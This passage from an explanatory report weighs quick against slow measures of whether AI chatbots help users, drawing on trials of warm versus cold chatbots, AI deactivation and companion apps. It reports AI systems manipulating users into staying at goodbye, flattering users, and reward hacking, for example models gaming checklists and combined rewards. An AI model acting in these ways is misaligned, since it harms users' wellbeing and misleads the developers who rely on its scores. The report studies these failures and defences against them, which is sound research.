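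The researchers then tested the effect on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave immediately or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye followed by one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply was plainer in this second experiment.

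| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| The user hasn't answered it | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

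Every kind of pressure made people stay longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave, and that many were just being polite. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing made people more curious than a neutral goodbye did, but they didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more.

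A company that also tracked whether people quit would probably notice a problem with begging and arm-grabbing. It would be less likely to notice a problem with the most effective tactic, which increased the number of messages about sixteenfold without making people more inclined to quit. Defenders argue that people leave products that are bad for them, but this works only if people notice how the product is treating them.

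The harm in the experiment was trivial, because participants lost only 80 seconds, and people's stated intention to quit an imaginary app may not match what they would do. But a tactic that works on strangers after 15 minutes could be used every night on someone who is lonely. The training target also affects how a chatbot handles goodbyes. Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" more often because users leave hearts when they sign off, whereas training on session length would favor delaying the goodbye.

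### Which behaviors are harder to fake?

All the behaviors discussed so far take place inside the product, where the company controls what people see and when. Others take place outside it. The table compares them by the easiest way for an AI system to raise each one. Its entries are judgments about how the measures work, because nobody has tested these behaviors side by side as targets.

| Behavior | How hard is it to fake? | Easiest way to raise it | Would that benefit people? |
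|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and session length | Very easy | Teasing headlines, autoplay, one more thing at goodbye | Rarely |
| Returning after a break | Fairly easy | Notifications, unfinished stories, daily streaks | Only if people are glad they came back |
| Leaving a job or home | Hard | Persuading people that their situation is unbearable | Only if it is, and they have somewhere better to go |
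| Sleep, recorded by a sensor | Fairly hard | Ending conversations at bedtime | Usually, for people who sleep too little |
| Hours spent with other people | Moderately hard | Suggesting that people call or visit a friend | Often, depending on the company |

Returning after a break is better evidence that a product helps people than session length is, because they have had time to think. The evidence is stronger if the company sends no reminders during the break, since users then have to remember the product and decide to open it. Someone who returns to a tax assistant every April without a reminder probably finds it useful, while someone who returns to a product every evening to avoid losing a 200-day streak may not.

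Leaving a job or a home is much harder than clicking a link, and people who report low satisfaction with either are more likely to leave. Departures are therefore useful evidence about the old situation, but they are not a good target. An assistant rewarded for departures could exaggerate a boss's faults, and one rewarded for preventing them could talk people into putting up with a bad boss. The number of departures also depends on rents and the job market, so a tenant who hates her flat may stay for years because she can't afford another.

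Sleep and time with other people have an advantage as targets because the easiest way to raise them is often to help the user. If an assistant stops chatting at midnight, the session is shorter, but the user may get another hour of sleep. To fake that hour, the assistant would have to fool the sensor, perhaps by getting the user to lie still. But more isn't always better, since people with depression sometimes sleep too much.

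Recording how much time a user spends with other people is easier than telling whether that time is good for her. An assistant could increase it by encouraging her to visit an old friend, or to go back to a partner who treats her badly. Her phone can record that two people spent the evening in the same room, but not whether she wanted to be there.

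## Do quick measures agree with slow ones when people use AI for weeks?

Researchers have to follow people for longer than one conversation to find out whether an AI system is good for them. Since 2025, several teams have done this in randomized trials, most of them lasting weeks. The trials include both quick measures, such as how much people enjoyed a chat or how they felt just after it, and slow measures, such as how lonely or depressed they have been lately.

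These trials are the closest so far to a direct test of whether a measure holds up under optimization. Researchers change the AI's behavior, or take the AI away, and record several measures in the same people. This can show whether a change that makes people like the chatbot more also makes them better off, whereas a survey of existing users can show only whether they are happier or unhappier than other people. A company that selects changes by how much users like the chatbot will make a change they like even if it doesn't make them better off.

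### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, built a chatbot whose friendliness they could adjust. They started with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta that represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Adding a pattern to those numbers can change the style of the model's replies. The researchers used about 16,000 pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies to compute a pattern, called a steering vector, that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely.

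With the full vector added, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, talked about itself and claimed to have had experiences of its own. With the vector subtracted, it was cold and formal. The researchers also made versions with half the vector in each direction and with no vector, for five in total. They used a vector instead of instructing the model to be friendly because users can undo an instruction by asking for a different tone. In simulated tests, such requests shifted a strongly steered chatbot by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, but shifted instructed models by about 4.

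The main trial recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK population on age, gender and race. Each person talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated government policy. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations for half of the participants. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a survey about a month later.

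The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. Most scores run from 0 to 100. The last two rows are in standard deviations (SD) and combine answers to standard questionnaires. Emotional health covers depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, with the WHO-5 as one of the measures, and social health covers loneliness and contact with friends and family.

| Measure | When people answered | Warm versions minus cold ones |
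|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | After every conversation | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | After every conversation | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | After every conversation | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Mood, adjusted for mood beforehand | After every conversation on emotional topics | +2.5 points, fading over the month |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Weekly | +10.3 points |
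| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Weekly | +6.0 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | Start and end of the month | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | Start and end of the month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health | Start and end of the month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

A company that judged by liking, mood or feeling understood would have chosen a warm version, with no detectable benefit to its users' health. The result for emotional health is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 SD. That would be a tenth of a point either way on a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation of 2. A satisfaction survey wouldn't have indicated a problem, since 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study.

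Collecting the ratings later would have helped somewhat. On the first day, people rated the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation, that gap had shrunk by 62%, to about 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. First impressions therefore greatly exaggerated how much people would enjoy a warm chatbot over a month. But even on the last day, people still rated the warm versions as more engaging, while the health questionnaires still showed no benefit from warmth.

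Helpfulness ratings agreed more closely with the slow measures. Neither warmth nor memory of earlier conversations raised helpfulness ratings or emotional health. People who discussed emotional topics rated the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful than people who debated policy did, and they ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD. However, three comparisons are too few to establish a rule, and Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering advice higher in quality.

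People who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot for a month had about the same emotional health as people who had only one conversation, while those who debated policy for a month had better emotional health. So the result for emotional topics may mean that debating policy helped people, not that talking about feelings harmed them. But Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single conversation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

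### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes long after they stop giving much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues tracked liking with the ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They tracked wanting by asking people every week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

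This sadness increased by about 1.9 points a week on average, and it increased faster with the warm versions. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. They estimate one more for every 11 people when comparing warm chats about emotional topics with cold debates about policy.

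The rise in sadness may not be a sign of harm. Most of it came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and people also feel sad at the end of a good holiday. Kirk and colleagues reply that in a healthy relationship, growing attachment comes with growing closeness or some benefit, and they found neither here.

The researchers also tested attachment through people's behavior. At the end of the study, participants learned that the researchers would shut down the servers, and could leave immediately or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot. Staying took extra time but didn't increase their pay. The 44% who stayed had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left (66 points against 36), which is some evidence that the answers about sadness reflected attachment.

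Yet the researchers found no significant difference in goodbyes between the warm and cold versions. The share of people who said goodbye was highest for a moderately warm chatbot but also high for the coldest one, so averaging hid the pattern. People may have had different reasons for staying to say goodbye. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative toward it afterward, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A company that counted goodbyes as a sign of affection would have misread the coldest group.

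The odds of saying goodbye were also about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. The researchers again didn't form the two groups at random, but the difference is consistent with the growing sadness.

If wanting can rise while liking falls, someone can keep returning to a chatbot they enjoy less each week, so return visits are a worse guide to enjoyment than they seem. Kirk and colleagues found that liking, sadness at parting and interest in future AI companionship all peaked when they added half the steering vector. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model behaved as if someone had added 0.28 of the vector, more than halfway to the peak. The researchers suggest that one cause may be training on the preferences people express after a single conversation, when warmth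 is most appealing.

### Advice that people follow but don't benefit from

Following a chatbot's advice takes more effort than rating it, so it might be a better sign that the advice was good. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people follow such advice, using a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with about 60% of the hobby group, which had also received suggestions. Even when the personal issue was very severe, 62% said they had followed it.

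The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored slightly lower than people who had chatted about hobbies. At the follow-up, there was no difference, so the quick measure had made the personal conversations look worse than they turned out to be. A developer who trained an assistant on that immediate score would reward it for steering people from their problems toward their hobbies. That would be bad for someone who has been putting off a doctor's appointment and needs to talk about it.

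People who had followed the advice said it made them feel better, and rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. Their wellbeing scores had also improved more. But the difference was just as large among people who had followed advice about hobbies, and people who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons. A company that surveyed only users who followed its advice could therefore overestimate how much the advice helped.

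Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Wellbeing at the follow-up was slightly better than with impersonal advice, but no better than after a chat about hobbies. The trial shows that people can follow an assistant's advice in large numbers without gaining more than they would from casual conversation, but it had no group without a chatbot, so it can't rule out that the advice helped.

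### Comfort without company

A chatbot can calm someone in a single evening, but loneliness also depends on whether that person has anyone to call. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and other psychologists that separated the two. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, writing one sentence in a journal, or chatting with Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend.

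Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam, a chatbot, than after journaling. But loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by only about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a judge scoring the transcripts for empathy would have rated the chatbot higher. Li thinks students who chatted with Sam may have missed the chance to give support as well as receive it.

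After the trial, the students with a human partner were the most likely to continue, followed by the chatbot users and then the journal writers. In this case, whether people chose to continue was a fairly good guide to what had helped them. The researchers caution that students have many chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated older adults.

Continued use was less informative in a trial of Replika, a popular companion app. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, though people who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026)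 notes that, four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. People may keep playing a word game simply because they enjoy it, and some may keep talking to a chatbot for the same reason.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, by text, in a neutral voice or in a more expressive one. People spent the most time with the expressive voice, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. After adjusting for time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users. But voice made people talk for longer, so the adjusted result doesn't show that switching someone from text to voice would leave them less lonely overall.

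With every version, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so a breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did time with other people. Because every participant had a chatbot, Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, had caused either change.

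Two measures can also disagree because the AI changes how people see their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of a representative US sample. A sycophantic chatbot gave people immediate emotional support but left them less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between styles of reply, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood. A company would see that users felt supported and preferred the sycophantic style, but not that they had become less satisfied with their interactions with other people.

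### Two weeks without AI assistants

Most people use AI assistants for practical tasks, not company, and many already use one every day. For them, the most informative experiment may be to take the assistant away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

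The two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group (about a fifth of a point on a typical 0–10 scale). They also met more people in person and felt they had more social support. In daily reports, the difference in time spent socializing grew over the two weeks, although the average difference wasn't significant. Working time didn't measurably change. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

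About 42% reported better social interactions, another 42% noticed little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones. Some people explained that they had asked a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT, and others said they were less distracted in conversation.

Neither people's emotional state nor their general wellbeing changed measurably during the break. A company that asked its users how they felt would have missed the effect on loneliness. The slow measures also gave different results from one another, so waiting a few weeks isn't enough if the questionnaire leaves out the part of life the product affects.

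The trial also shows why economists' methods can't settle the matter. To join, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which implies they valued a week's access at no more than that. Economists often use such prices to estimate how much a product benefits people. The price may well reflect the hours ChatGPT saves at work, but people who haven't noticed that they ask colleagues fewer questions can't account for the lost conversations.

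The evidence has some weaknesses. The final survey was completed by 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the one-day group, so the remaining participants may have differed between groups. The researchers got similar results when they reweighted the data to correct for this. Of those who finished in the two-week group, 81% had fully kept to the break. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* reports that OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants, and that the researchers said the company had no role in the design or analysis.

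### An app that seems to have helped

At least one trial has found that AI can improve wellbeing. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the wellness app Flourish. This app never pressured users to stay when De Freitas and colleagues audited how apps respond to goodbyes. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US colleges to either get the app for six weeks or go on a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks about the user's mood, talks it through and suggests an activity, such as complimenting someone or going for a walk in nature.

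By the sixth week, app users reported more pleasant feelings than the waiting-list group, by 0.33 SD. They also gained more in belonging and resilience, and their loneliness fell faster. The researchers found no significant effect on unpleasant feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Whether a company found a benefit would therefore have depended on whether it asked about pleasant feelings or depression. Both results could be right, since most of these students weren't ill to begin with.

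Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, presumably because students made friends. Without the waiting-list group, the whole improvement would have looked like an effect of the app.

A waiting list is a weak comparison because students on it know they aren't getting the app. Some of the benefit could come from app users feeling supported or wanting to give the expected answer. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third, Julian De Freitas, advises it and owns shares. Still, the result is plausible. The researchers suspect much of the social benefit came from the app's suggestions for connecting with other people, but they tested the whole app at once, so they can't be sure.

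### A year with Character.AI

Few trials last longer than six weeks, so the evidence on longer use comes mainly from surveys. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. People who used the app more intensely reported higher wellbeing. But among people who used it equally intensely, those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing. A company that looked only at intensity of use would have concluded its product was good for people.

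The purpose of use is also hard to measure. Only 11.8% of users named companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 92.9% of the 237 people who shared their chat histories had at least one conversation that the researchers' classifier counted as companionship. In an analysis based on those histories, companionship was still linked to lower wellbeing, but intensity was no longer linked to higher wellbeing.

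Unhappy people may turn to chatbots for company, in which case the app didn't cause their unhappiness. To study the order of events, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. People who were heavily involved with the chatbots at the start tended to stay that way. Those who were more involved at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing a year earlier.

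The results fit the idea that chatbots take time away from friends, but they don't establish it. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it fell before or after people became more involved with chatbots. Someone may start talking to a chatbot because their best friend moved away, for example. The associations were also small, and only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. People who started with lower wellbeing were more likely to return, and the researchers tried to correct for this. The deactivation trial is better evidence that AI can reduce time with other people, although it involved a different product and mostly practical use.

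### How much weight can the slow measures carry?

Nearly all the slow measures in these studies, like the quick ones, are self-reports. If people who like a chatbot give more favorable answers to every question, the slow measures are not an independent check. The results of Kirk and colleagues count against this, because the warm versions raised people's ratings of the chatbot but did not change their answers about depression or loneliness. In the deactivation trial, a general wish to please the researchers should have improved answers about mood as well as loneliness, but answers about mood did not improve.

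That reassurance is limited, because participants usually know which group they are in. Someone who earns $80 for staying off AI for two weeks can guess what the researchers hope to find. In the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, hints about the expected result shifted behavior by 0.13 SD on average, which is more than the 0.10 SD effect on loneliness during the break. Such guesses may have affected what participants reported. Two weeks after the trial, people who had taken the long break said they were using AI much less than the others, but Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in use among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records. This problem is less serious in the trial of warm and cold chatbots, since each person used only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

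A quick measure can be accurate even when a slow one doesn't move. If a warm chatbot lifts someone's mood by 2.5 points out of 100 for a whole hour, their average mood over a 16-hour day rises by only about 0.16 points, which is too small for a monthly questionnaire to detect. That lift still isn't evidence that the person's month went better.

A few minutes of use a day may also be too little to reveal the harm that hours a day could do. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful advice before anyone saw it, and most of the trials recruited from the general population. The trials therefore provide little evidence about people in a crisis who talk to a chatbot through the night. Several also used models from 2024, but the deactivation trial, which ran from May to July 2026, tested the assistants people were using at the time.

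The most important gap is that none of these trials trained an AI system on the slow measures, so they don't show whether those measures would hold up under optimization. A chatbot trained to lower loneliness scores might learn to suggest calling a friend or to persuade people that they don't need friends. The difference between quick and slow measures might also be larger in a real product, because Kirk and colleagues adjusted only warmth, while a system being optimized could change its timing, topics and flattery all at once.

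## Which combinations of measures are hard to corrupt?

An AI assistant can raise most of the measures described so far with at least one simple trick. For example, it can raise its rating by complimenting the user, or lengthen a session by promising that it has one more thing to say. A company could score its assistant on several measures, so that a trick that raises only one adds little to the total. Whether this works depends on how the company combines the measures and whether one trick can raise several of them.

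### Averages and minimums

In the earlier model of help and manipulation, each unit of help adds 1 point to the score and each unit of manipulation adds 3. The system chooses one unit of help and three of manipulation, so the score rises by 10 points, 9 of which come from manipulation.

Now suppose the score is the average of k measures. Help raises every measure by 1 point per unit, but each measure needs its own kind of manipulation, such as compliments for the mood rating and reminders for return visits. A unit of any one kind adds 3 points to one measure, and therefore 3/k to the average. The system chooses the amounts that maximize

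w + (3/k)(s₁ + … + sₖ) − (w² + s₁² + … + sₖ²)/2.

It still chooses one unit of help and 3/k units of each kind of manipulation. Each kind adds 9/k² to the average, so the k kinds together add 9/k.

| Number of measures | Manipulation of each kind | Total manipulation | Points from help | Points from manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

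With nine measures, half of the rise in the score is real if manipulation is harmless, but the total amount of manipulation is the same as with one. If each unit of manipulation lowers wellbeing by 0.5 points, people end up 0.5 points worse off whether the company uses one measure or nine. The extra measures make the score less misleading without making the assistant better. They reduce the harm only if small amounts of manipulation do disproportionately little damage. For example, if each kind of manipulation does harm equal to 0.05 times the square of its amount, going from one measure to nine reduces the total harm from 0.45 points to 0.05.

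Averaging measures gives no protection against a trick that raises all of them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy raised ratings of quality, trust and the intention to return. A unit of flattery that adds 3 points to each of nine such measures also adds 3 points to their average, so the system uses three units of it, as before.

The company could instead use the lowest of the measures as the score. Suppose two measures start equal, and only real help can raise one of them. Manipulating the other doesn't raise the lowest score, so the system doesn't do it. The score rises by 1 point, all of it real, whereas the average of the two measures would rise by 3.25 points, 2.25 of them false. But the rule works only if at least one measure can't be manipulated. If the system can manipulate both, each by a different method, the lowest-score rule produces 4.5 points of false gain, the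 same as averaging.

Random error weakens the rule. If each measure has an error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the corruptible measure will be the lower one about half the time at first, so a system can again improve its result by manipulating that measure. It ends up using about half a unit of manipulation. The lower of the two scores is also on average 0.56 points below their true level, so a system can raise it by making people's answers less variable, for instance by getting them used to giving the same number to everything. A company can limit both problems by comparing averages over thousands of users instead of taking the lowest answer from each person.

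### Rewarding the tasks that are easy to measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed a similar problem in 1991. They studied how to pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them well. If time spent on one task leaves less for another, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. Teachers who are paid for test scores, for example, may spend less time teaching curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that if people do some useful work without a bonus, the best contract can be a flat wage, even though the measured task is valuable.

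An AI model behaves fairly helpfully before anyone trains it on ratings, much as most teachers would teach without a bonus. If a company rewards the model strongly for quick ratings and adds a small reward for a noisy monthly questionnaire, training will still mostly push the model toward high quick ratings, so the company may also have to weaken that reward.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that strong incentives for the first job can't draw effort away from the second. Similarly, a company could strongly optimize one model to write code that runs, and optimize a separate model for personal advice much less strongly.

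### What happens when developers combine rewards

Most experiments on combining rewards involve tasks such as mathematics or summarizing, where results are easier to check than wellbeing. In *Helping or Herding?*, an early example from Google, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same human preferences and averaged their scores. When the five had separate initial training, the summaries they selected beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 85% for a single reward model. But the five also had errors in common. All of them scored lists too highly, and an assistant trained on their average score began to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers people had preferred were lists.

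Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a group of AI judges provides. Nine models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' mistakes correlated at 0.39 on average. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

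k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. For these nine, that is about 2.2, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

By the same formula, three measures whose errors correlate at 0.1 provide as much information as 2.5 independent measures, which is more than Kohli's nine judges provide. So a company with one good life-satisfaction question would probably learn more by adding a sleep sensor and a friend's report than by adding eight more questions in the same chat window.

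Agreement among measures can't reveal an error they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for any group of scores. If every measure overstates the wellbeing of flattered users by one point, the data look exactly as they would if those users were one point better off. Only outside information can distinguish the two cases. A single outside check can also mislead, because its errors look like errors that all the other measures share. Two outside checks can solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to those of the original measures.

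A small amount of trustworthy information may make a measure much harder to corrupt. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a small model on school mathematics by asking AI evaluators whether its answers were correct. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, even when the reward was averaged across four evaluators. In another run, a single evaluator was given the true answer to 1% of the problems, and accuracy slipped only slightly. Wellbeing has no answer key, so the 1% figure doesn't apply to it. The result still suggests spending money on a few hard-to-fake measurements before buying many more cheap ones.

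When a measure is a weighted sum, a system can make up for failing at something important by doing more of something easy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model trained on checklists for medical answers. Its score on a benchmark with similar checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. The researchers then grouped related checklist items so that a group counted only if the answer met all of them and did nothing that defeated their purpose, such as delaying urgent care. That raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the 54.1 the model scored before training.

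*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to combine a reward for correct mathematics with a reward for short answers. The table shows results for one of the models tested, which had four attempts at each problem.

| How the rewards combine | Problems solved at least once in four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 310 |
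| Average of the two | 22% | 9 |
| Lowest of the two | 22% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58% | 175 |

The lowest-score rule failed even though it gives no reward for a short wrong answer. It also gives none for a long correct answer, so the model got its rewards mainly from short guesses that happened to be right. The last rule in the table gives half the reward for a long correct answer and the full reward for a short correct one. It was the only rule for combining the two rewards that kept most of the accuracy.

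To use that rule for wellbeing, a company would need one measure it trusts more than the others. Li and colleagues propose training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes the model's behavior least, because they expect easily gamed rewards to lead to unfamiliar behavior. In their mathematics tests, the easily gamed rewards changed the model 2.8 to 23 times as much as the reward for correctness did. This is a practical way to check whether a measure is easily gamed before a product reaches users. But a measure may also change the model very little because it barely responds to anything, and the researchers warn that the measure with the smallest effect doesn't necessarily match the true goal.

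*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) goes further and trains a system against a set of plausible proxies that are all sufficiently correlated with the true goal. This protects against more kinds of error, but a company would have to know how strongly its measures correlate with wellbeing while a system is optimizing them. Majka and El-Mhamdi list combining several proxies as an open problem in their field.

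### Nine ways to protect a measure

A company can also change when it collects a measure, who collects it and how it uses the result. The entries in this table are judgments about how each design works, because researchers have not tested most of the designs on wellbeing measures that an AI system is optimizing.

| Design | What it blocks | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out measure | Tricks that raise only the measures used in training | Tricks that raise both |
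| Follow-up after weeks | Brief lifts in mood, and advice that soon disappoints | Lasting changes in what people want |
| Collection by an independent body | Favorable timing, wording and choice of respondents | Anything that changes people before the survey |
| Reports from friends or family | The user's politeness and use of the scale | Feelings the user hides, and users who have nobody to ask |
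| Random periods without the product | Credit for improvements that would have happened anyway | Harm that outlasts the break |
| Rotated questions | Tricks that suit one particular question | Tricks that raise the answers to every question |
| Calibration questions | Changes in how people use every scale | Changes only in how people rate their own lives |
| Limits on harm | Making up for damage to one part of life with gains in another | Harms that nobody listed |
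| Weaker optimization | Extreme behavior that nobody has tested | Mild manipulation of a great many people |

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, provide the closest evidence on rotated questions. They trained models on checklists for medical and scientific answers, and left out a random part of each checklist at every step so that no item always earned a reward. Without this rotation, the largest model's score on science questions, as given by a stronger judge, peaked and then fell by 21.5 points. With about half of the items left out at each step, the score still fell, but by less (16.4 points).

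Rotation works better if similar questions drop out together. If a survey asks whether people felt happy, cheerful and in good spirits, and each question drops out independently half the time, all three are missing only one time in eight. The other seven times, a system can raise its score by briefly cheering people up. A company should therefore rotate whole topics, such as mood, sleep and friendships.

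Random breaks from a product work well as a check, as in the two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues, but they would be dangerous as a target. A system rewarded for the difference between people's wellbeing with and without the product could increase that difference by making people dependent on it, so that they felt worse during the break.

Reports from a user's friends are attractive because an assistant has little influence over people it never talks to. But the loneliest users may have no one to nominate, and a company that judged its assistant only by users with a willing friend would leave out the people most at risk from a companion app.

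Calibration questions only partly correct for differences in how people use scales. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of this variation is common to all questions, and the rest is specific to the question's subject.

A limit on harm might be that loneliness must not rise by more than 0.05 standard deviations (SD). The company should make this a condition of release, because a system can trade off a penalty inside the training score against other parts of the score. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a constraint with an adjustable penalty led to the same nine-token guesses as simple averaging.

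### How a held-out measure turns into a target

A company can keep a measure out of training and still optimize it by using it to choose which model to release. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of its assistant on ratings, surveys the users of each about their life satisfaction, and releases the version with the best result. This selects for whatever raises the survey answers.

Suppose the versions' real effects on life satisfaction vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 SD, and the amounts by which they inflate the answers vary independently by the same amount. The highest-scoring of 20 versions will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so even a survey with no random error would show a gain of about 0.053 SD, half of it false. If each release builds on the last and the pattern continues, six releases would raise measured life satisfaction by 0.32 SD but actual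 life satisfaction by only 0.16 SD. Repeating the survey with new users would reproduce these gains, because a new sample removes only random errors.

Comparing more versions makes this worse, but slowly. Afrin and Shihab show that if errors have light tails, the exploitable error grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of versions. With bell-curve errors, the largest error among 1,000 versions is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, less than twice the figure for 20 versions. Repeated releases do more damage, because each one adds to the false gain of the last. Engineers who see the results also learn which features raise the survey score and build more of them.

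Using the survey only to reject bad versions selects much less strongly for high survey scores. If the company rejects the worst tenth and chooses among the rest on other grounds, the average version it releases scores about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean on the survey, compared with 1.87 when it picks the version with the highest score. The survey will therefore stay informative for longer. The company can also set aside another measure, check it only once a year, and replace the survey if the two begin to diverge.

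### A protocol for a million users

A company whose general-purpose assistant has a million users might want to know whether a major update is good for those users. It could divide its measures by how it uses them.

| Use | Measure | Who collects it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | "Looking back, did this conversation help you?" | The company | Two weeks after a randomly chosen conversation |
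| Deciding on release | Life evaluation (0–10) and a short loneliness questionnaire, with three calibration questions | An independent survey organization | Before the update, and 4 and 12 weeks after it |
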